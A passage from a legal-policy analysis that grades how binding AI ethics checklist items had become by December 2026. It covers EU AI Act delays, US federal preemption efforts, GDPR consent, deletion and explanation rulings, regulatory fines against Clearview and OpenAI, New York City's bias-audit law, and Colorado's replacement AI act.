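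In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and postponing a requirement does not make it less demanding. The criticism is largely fair for the core duties, which the Omnibus left in place, but less fair for machinery or for products that benefit from the new, narrower definition of a safety component.

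The delay will also have some permanent effects. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The preamble extends this exemption to new units of the same model. A CV-sorting program first sold in early 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to meet them from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. For most other buyers, the reach note should read "new or significantly changed systems only".

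### How a grade falls, or fails to rise

A vetoed bill does not raise an item's grade. Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The shutdown item therefore did not reach grade 2 in California.

Executive orders are easy to undo because a new president can revoke them without Congress. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A legislature has to vote again to repeal a statute, but it can do so before the statute's duties apply, as Colorado's did with its 2024 act.

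Lawsuits take longer, and their effect on a grade is less obvious. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification", or using AI to add realistic intimate body parts to someone's picture, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI asked for emergency relief three days before the law took effect on 1 August, and that the court refused because xAI had waited so long. On 4 September the court also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. The court did not discuss whether the ban was likely to violate free speech, and xAI appealed.

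The Minnesota ban belongs at 3, not 4, because the judge who ruled on it only declined to suspend the law and did not apply it to anyone.

A lawsuit can also narrow a rule's reach without changing its text. While Colorado's original act was still law, the state agreed not to enforce it against xAI until the court had decided on an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The reach note would have had to exclude xAI during that period.

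### Federal attempts to override state laws

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which American lawyers call preemption. A broad federal statute could therefore lower the grades of many items at once, but as of December 2026, Congress has not passed one.

In November 2025, after the Senate had rejected their moratorium that summer, Republicans in Congress were circulating new language to block state enforcement of AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump's executive order followed in December, putting grants from a federal broadband fund at stake. According to Axios, the Commerce Department was to identify state laws for a new Justice Department task force to consider. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported the creation of the task force in January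 2026. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* pointed out that the order itself displaced no state law.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the other routes the administration then tried. In a framework published in March, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, voted to seek comment on a policy statement, which argues that a law like Colorado's gives way wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final policy statement would only set out the agency's view, and a court could reject it. By the end of November, no court had overridden a state AI law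 as a result of the task force's work or the FTC's theory.

Congress could override state AI laws, which the executive branch cannot do. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July the same pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described as a proposal for audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. California has already legislated on transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois on audits. The bill would leave alone general laws, rules for companies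 that only use AI, protections for minors and the states' own purchasing.

On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which the federal rule would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but not stricter ones. This could raise an item's grade in states with no rule of their own without lowering it elsewhere, although someone would have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

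Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections but think a federal standard has become possible. For now, state AI laws keep their current grades unless a court blocks them or the states change them.

### Common mistakes

Preambles often lead graders to score items as more binding than they are. Recital 27 of the AI Act, for example, lists environmental well-being as one of seven non-binding principles. A grader who mistook the recital for a duty would score the item 2 or 3, but the recital alone justifies only a 1.

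American bills are easy to mistake for laws because they often have "Act" in their names from the start. The FRONTIER Act, for example, has sponsors from both parties but is still a bill.

Sometimes the rule is older than the checklist. The GDPR, for example, predates O'Reilly's questions about consent. The consent items still deserve a high grade, but the checklist cannot have caused the rule. Putting the two dates side by side is usually enough to catch this.

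Partial matches are harder to spot. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for possible bias. This is close to O'Reilly's question about whether training data is fair and representative. It only partly matches the question about whether error rates differ between user groups, because a system trained on carefully checked data can still make more mistakes about one group than another.

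### When careful graders disagree

Two people can apply all five tests properly to O'Reilly's shutdown question and still reach different grades. One gives it a 2 because Article 14 of the AI Act includes a stop function, and providers can be fined for breaching the duty, but it does not apply yet. The other gives it a 3 because EU machinery law has long required emergency stops on most machines, and some of those machines now run on AI.

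They disagree about whether halting a machine counts as shutting down software. The 2 is probably the better grade, because Patil and his co-authors were asking about software in production, and a robot arm can stop moving while its software keeps running.

Graders could also disagree about how closely Article 14 matches the O'Reilly question, which is about whether the team that built the software can turn it off. The article requires a stop function only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a grader may doubt that every high-risk system needs one. It also provides the function for the person overseeing the system, who usually works for the customer. However, Schnitzer and colleagues include a missing stop function among the 40 AI-specific risks they derived from the Act, which supports a fairly close match.

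Clear instructions reduce such disagreements but do not remove them. The four raters who sorted the 87 duties in that study all had backgrounds in AI engineering or research and worked at the same institution. They practised on 21 duties and revised their rulebook until they agreed well enough to continue. Their agreement was then measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 across pairs of raters and types of duty. The lowest figure was for whether a duty addressed a risk specific to AI, a judgement much like the one needed for the match note.

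Graders should therefore work separately before comparing results. Where they cannot agree, they should also publish the second most favored grade. For the shutdown question, the entry would read "2, or 3 if we count emergency stops on machinery".

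## Privacy, consent, explanation and human review

Most privacy items are among the easiest to grade because the law is older than the checklist. When Patil and colleagues published their checklist on 17 July 2018, the GDPR already covered its questions on consent, data security and redress. It also covered items that deon added later that year on deleting data on request, scheduling the deletion of other data, and explaining decisions. Some of these rules were older than the GDPR. A 1995 EU directive gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machine.

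The checklists therefore mostly repeated existing law, at least in Europe. Patil and his co-authors were writing in the United States, which had no general federal privacy statute. California had passed its own less than three weeks earlier, but it did not apply until 2020, so the consent questions were still only advice for many American readers.

### What the GDPR already required

The three consent questions correspond to Articles 6 and 7 of the GDPR. Article 6 lists consent as one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. Under Article 7, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that people gave it, must ask for it in plain language, and must make it as easy to withdraw as to give.

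However, a company can often lawfully rely on "legitimate interest" instead of asking for consent. Article 6 allows this if people's rights do not outweigh the company's purpose. OpenAI chose this ground for training its models after Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. According to Chiara (2025), the company also let users opt out of training on their conversations and gave people a way to object to the use of their data. The consent item in DrivenData's checklist is stricter than the law because it requires people to "affirmatively opt-in".

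Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and Article 33 usually gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach. O'Reilly's question was about having a plan to protect data, but a regulator can fine a company for poor defences even if it has a plan. Britain's regulator fined British Airways £20 million in 2020 over an attack that exposed the data of more than 400,000 customers.

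Article 17 lets people have their data erased in several situations, for example when an organisation has no legal ground for holding it. Article 5 forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited how long SCHUFA, the German credit agency, could keep insolvency records. When a German court releases someone from their remaining debts, the public insolvency register shows this for six months, but SCHUFA kept its own copy for three years. The Court held that SCHUFA had no legal ground for keeping the record longer than the register did, and that people could have it erased.

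Removing one person's data from a trained model is harder than erasing a row from a database, because what the model learned from that data is spread across its parameters. The developer may have to train the model again. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in a soft-law opinion that a regulator could order a company to erase a model it had developed unlawfully.

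Article 35 of the GDPR sets out the duty to write an impact assessment. The closest O'Reilly question is the first, on listing how people could attack or abuse the technology, but the assessment must also cover harm from normal use.

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation. The Court of Justice interpreted it in 2023 in a case against the Austrian postal company, which had used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings from social and demographic data. One person, offended by the party the algorithm had picked, demanded €1,000. The Court held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the harm it causes need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. The redress item in the O'Reilly checklist refers to something different, a mechanism that the team itself would set up.

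### How the SCHUFA case widened Article 22

Article 22 applies to decisions that are "solely" automated and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. An organisation could arguably avoid the article by involving an employee somewhere in the process, because the decision would then not be "solely" automated.

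SCHUFA's other case from December 2023 narrowed that loophole. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score asked how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself a decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

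In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly. It reasoned that if a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score, the score itself significantly affects the person. On a narrower reading, it added, only the lender would owe the person an explanation, and lenders usually do not know how the credit agency, in this case SCHUFA, calculated the score. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the duty now falls on the agency as well. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the Court also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

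It is still unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a credit score for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. If the lender treats the score as one factor among several and its staff often depart from it, Article 22 may not apply to either the lender or the agency that produced the score.

### Fines that companies ignored or overturned

Clearview AI collects photos of faces from the web without asking the people in them and sells searches of the collection, mainly to police forces. The company says it has more than 60 billion images, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The Dutch regulator fined it in May 2024 for processing biometric data without a legal ground, and issued four orders that would effectively end its operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined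 for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine on Clearview AI* traces the Greek case to a complaint that the company had not answered one person's request to see their data.

| Company and regulator | Fine | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview, Netherlands | €30.5 million | Not appealed; regulator did not expect payment |
| Clearview, France, Greece and Italy | €20 million each | Not challenged; ignored, according to noyb |
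| Clearview, United Kingdom | £7.5 million | Court of Appeal hearing in October 2026 |
| OpenAI, Italy | €15 million | Annulled in March 2026 |
| Character.AI, Italy | €158,000 | Announced in July 2026 |

Clearview's chief legal officer told Reuters that the company had no premises or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision "unenforceable" (Insurance Journal, 2024). That description has been largely accurate so far. The Dutch regulator admitted that it did not expect to receive the money, and France's fine was still unpaid at the time (DutchNews, 2024). In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint because prosecutors can pursue a company's managers personally.

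Britain is the exception because Clearview appealed there. The GDPR and its British version cover a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in their territory. In 2023 a tribunal held that the regulator had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal largely reversed this in October 2025, and ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) notes that serving foreign police forces did not put the company beyond British law. Clearview appealed again. The charity Privacy International replied that a private company cannot claim the immunity of its government customers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. When the hearing ended on 21 October 2026, no court had ruled on whether Clearview had broken the rules. The company has more at stake than the £7.5 million fine. It argued that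 an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

OpenAI also contested its fine. The Garante had alleged that the company trained its models without a legal ground, told users too little, had no age checks and failed to report a data breach in March 2023. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without considering these allegations. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in the EU answers to the regulator of its home country on cross-border matters. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court held that the case belonged in Ireland because Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine.

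Lawyers disagree about what happens now. ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. For example, OpenAI had 72 hours to report the data breach and founded the Irish company four days after the breach happened. If Christakis and Monga are right, a foreign company could launch across Europe and then open an office just before any regulator reached a decision. Other regulators had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland, so they presumably thought the Irish regulator could act on at least some of them.

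A single first-instance judge made the ruling. In June the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists no appeal.

Several commentators called this the only GDPR fine over the launch of a generative AI product, but the Garante had also fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million in 2025. In July 2026 it fined Character.AI a much smaller amount for failings that included poor notices to users and a late impact assessment, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* reported.

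AI companies are not unusual in this respect. Courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators have announced since 2018, according to a count cited by PPC Land. Grade 4, the top of the scale, requires a published decision but not payment of a fine, so an item can reach it even if the company concerned carries on as before.

### American orders to delete models

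The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes required companies to delete models built from personal data. It relies on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, or on the federal law that protects children's data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo app had used customers' pictures to train facial recognition and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete those pictures and the models it had developed with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and to delete any algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and had to delete models built on customers'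 images.

Neither the O'Reilly checklist nor deon includes deleting a model, so the regulators went further than the lists here. The threat of deletion is probably more serious to an AI company than most fines, since the company could lose its product. But all three companies settled, so no judge had to decide after a full trial whether the Commission may demand deletion.

Private lawsuits have been less effective, at least against Clearview. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out its settlement with people who said it had misused their photos. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reported that the judges thought a deal with such "meager" benefits needed the agreement of someone representing the nationwide group. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reported that they also thought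 the deal mainly preserved the lawyers' chance of a large payment.

### Explanation and review in newer law

The GDPR is vaguer about explanation than about consent. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and lawyers argued for years about whether this meant explaining a particular decision or only the system in general. The Court of Justice mostly settled the question in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their data, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

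Article 86 of the AI Act extends this right to decisions that people make with a machine's help. A person harmed by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers high-risk systems in most of the listed sensitive areas. Article 86 would still apply to a loan refusal even if a bank employee's involvement took it outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

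The date Article 86 starts to apply is less clear. The article is outside Chapter III, which contains the postponed high-risk requirements, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, which Chapter III defines. A grade of 2 probably fits the extension best until December 2027, with 3 as the alternative.

California's regulations on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover systems that make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business without such a reviewer must tell people beforehand that it uses the system and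 explain, on request, how it used their data. It must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include one for hiring and admissions tools that only assess ability and do not unlawfully discriminate. California exempts most small businesses, but Colorado's new statute, which starts on the same day, does not.

California's test for human involvement closely resembles the guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR that European regulators finalised in 2018. Under those guidelines, human review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines were not binding, but California's test is.

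### Whether consent and review are formalities

Critics of these rules argue that people click "agree" without reading and that reviewers approve whatever the machine suggests. They have good evidence for the first claim. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this. A real company could have recorded nearly all of them as agreeing and marked all three consent items on the O'Reilly checklist as done.

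The evidence on human review is more mixed. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

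Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a technical fault that made some scores wrong for a time as a natural experiment. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval for some departures from the score.

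The results may differ partly because the county's workers had information of their own, such as what the caller had told them, while the radiologists and the supposed AI judged the same image. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, is roughly consistent with this. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI. Human review may therefore correct fewer errors as AI improves, though people may still want a human to hear their case.

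Courts can reject a human review that is only for show. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had checked the cases, but the court found Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. California's test could also rule out such reviews, because it requires a reviewer to consider other relevant information and not just the output. But it does not require a business to show that its reviewers catch mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) proposed that government agencies should have to produce such evidence before they adopt a system.

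### Grades as of December 2026

| Item | Main rule | Grade | Match with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | GDPR Articles 6 and 7 | 4 | Partial: other legal grounds can replace consent |
| Data security | GDPR Article 32 | 4 | Close |
| Redress | GDPR Article 82 | 4 | Partial: a claim for damages, not a mechanism the team runs |
| Deletion on request | GDPR Article 17 | 4 | Close for databases, uncertain for trained models |
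| Retention limits | GDPR Article 5 | 4 | Close |
| Impact assessment | GDPR Article 35 | 4 | Loose |
| Explaining decisions | GDPR Article 15 | 4 | Close for fully automated decisions; Article 86 of the AI Act, for other decisions, is at 2 |
| Human review | GDPR Article 22 | 4 | Close for fully automated decisions |

These grades depend heavily on Europe. Under American law alone, consent would still get a 4 because of the Everalbum order. Explanation would also score well for credit, where lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, but much lower elsewhere. Human review of private companies' decisions would probably get a 2, and would rise to 3 when California's regulations start to apply on 1 January.

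## Bias testing and fairness audits

Fairness ranked at or near the top of every count of AI principles, so if repetition alone turned checklist items into law, fairness should have become binding more fully than almost any other item. Five of the thirteen O'Reilly questions concern fairness, covering training data, sources of bias, fairness across groups, error rates and drift. Legislators and regulators have since adopted rules that resemble all five, although most of these rules impose only procedural duties. Colorado's 2024 duty of care went further, but the state repealed it before it applied.

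The general ban on discrimination is much older than the checklists. In 1971 the US Supreme Court held that a hiring test can be illegal if it excludes far more Black than white applicants and has no proven connection to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. In 1978 federal agencies added the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which officials generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's. A rate below 80% prompts an inquiry but is not automatically illegal, because the employer can still defend the test as necessary for the job.

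### How a New York bias audit works

New York City's Local Law 144 made employers do this kind of arithmetic on their hiring software every year. The city adopted the law in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out most of the procedure:

1. The employer or employment agency decides whether the law covers its software. It does if the software scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion, and the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.
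2. An independent auditor tests the software. The auditor cannot have helped to build, distribute or use it, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.
3. The auditor collects data on how the software treated real candidates, sometimes from several employers. Test data is acceptable only if there is too little real data.
4. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.
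5. The employer posts a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group.
6. The employer notifies candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process if there is one, but the employer does not have to offer one.

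A vendor can arrange an audit of its own product, but the law makes only the employer or agency responsible for having one.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. These figures come from the city's own example, in which software screens 2,571 applicants:

| Comparison | Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
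|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By race | White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| By race | Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| By race and sex | White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| By race and sex | Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

For Black applicants, the calculation is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. The ratio for Native American women is just below four-fifths, but there are only 17 of them. If the software had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that, like this one, makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

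When software scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. In the city's second example, software rates applicants for "culture fit". 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of the highest-scoring groups, which gives a ratio of 0.33.

An employer with that result could keep using the software without breaching Local Law 144. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action, whatever an audit finds. The employer might still lose a lawsuit under federal, state or city discrimination law.

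Local Law 144 matches O'Reilly's tenth question, on testing for fairness across user groups, but not the eleventh, on error rates, because an impact ratio compares only what share of each group advances. The audit also leaves out age and disability.

### Few published audits and little enforcement

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for bias audits from 391 employers, as a job applicant might, with up to 30 minutes for each search (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

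The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might give its output too little weight for the law to apply, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

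Suspiciously few of the published impact ratios, nine of 386, were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching.

Employers have a motive to withhold a bad result, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue them for discrimination. Breaking Local Law 144 costs at most $1,500 per violation per day, and losing a discrimination case can cost far more. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding results for this reason. But when a law requires publication and sets no pass mark, the firms with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish.

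In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, examined procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department that enforces the law. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation.

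The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's check of 32 companies. They found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the data used, whereas the department had found one problem. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so neither check covered employers that had published nothing.

In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The department has since changed leadership, and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts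 Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a tougher approach to consumer protection in general, which may or may not extend to hiring software.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado tried to regulate the discrimination itself with the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, both developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended disparate impact.

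The 2024 act required reasonable care, a weaker standard than a guarantee. A company that met all the other requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, according to a summary by the New Mexico Legislature. The attorney general could rebut that presumption with evidence.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect on 1 February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025, and a special session that August only postponed the start to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued, and the Justice Department soon joined the case. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April while the case was pending, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The attorney general also said the state would not enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI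 Landscape*.

On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which had broad bipartisan support. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it. The duty of care therefore reached grade 2 but not grade 3.

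| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped; older discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management program | Deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a major change | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering it | Dropped |
| Public statement about the systems in use | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
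| Developer's documentation | Uses, limits and data, plus how the developer tested for discrimination and checked data for bias | Kept, without the parts on testing and bias |
| Notice that AI is involved | Before the decision | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons and the AI's role | Kept in weaker form: a description of the decision and the AI's role, within 30 days |
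| Correction of personal data | After an adverse decision | Kept |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | Kept, if commercially reasonable |

Nearly all the duties that survive in Colorado's new act help individuals deal with decisions about them, and the duties that would have revealed patterns across many decisions are gone. A rejected applicant will be able to correct a wrong employment date and ask for a person to reconsider, but the company does not have to check whether its software rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones. The act covers explanation and human review fairly well but addresses none of the five O'Reilly questions on fairness.

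Some parts of the new act are stronger. For human review to count as meaningful, the reviewer must be trained, be able to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". The act also confirms that a developer can be liable under the state's existing discrimination law if a customer used its product as intended, with fault divided between the developer and the customer. It voids contract terms that would shift a company's own liability for discrimination to the other party. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

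The new Colorado act covers more technology than the old one did, according to the law firm Mintz, as reported in PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). It applies when an automated output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if a human makes the decision. It would probably cover software whose output a recruiter treats as one of several equal factors, which New York's law would not. The article's title is therefore a fair description of the act's scope, but not of its approach to bias testing, where Colorado did retreat.

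Enforcement will probably be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 most companies will get 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 came with a letter promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise was not binding and called for a grace period of at least a year (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It also objected to a presumption that software influenced a decision whenever its output matched the outcome, because a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. EPIC and two other consumer groups called for stronger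 rules.

### State laws that prohibit the result

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, promotion or discipline. Colorado gave up a similar rule. Illinois employers also cannot use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, and they must tell employees when they use AI for these purposes. The state postponed its detailed rules on these notices in June (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Illinois does not require a bias test, but without one an employer will find it hard to know whether it is complying.

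Connecticut encourages employers to test automated hiring tools for bias but does not require it. From October 2027, employers there must disclose that they use such tools, and courts hearing discrimination claims may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias.

Colorado's 2021 insurance law also survived the repeal. It prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through algorithms or outside consumer data, such as credit histories and shopping habits. Its regulations began with life insurers in 2023 and now also cover car and health insurance. They require insurers to document how they govern and test their models. Insurers subject to the 2021 law automatically comply with the 2026 act in their insurance business, but not when they hire staff.

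### The Workday case and the federal retreat

The most closely watched American case on hiring software relies on laws from the 1960s and later. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software without success. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed, reasoning that employers may have delegated screening to Workday and so made it their agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue.

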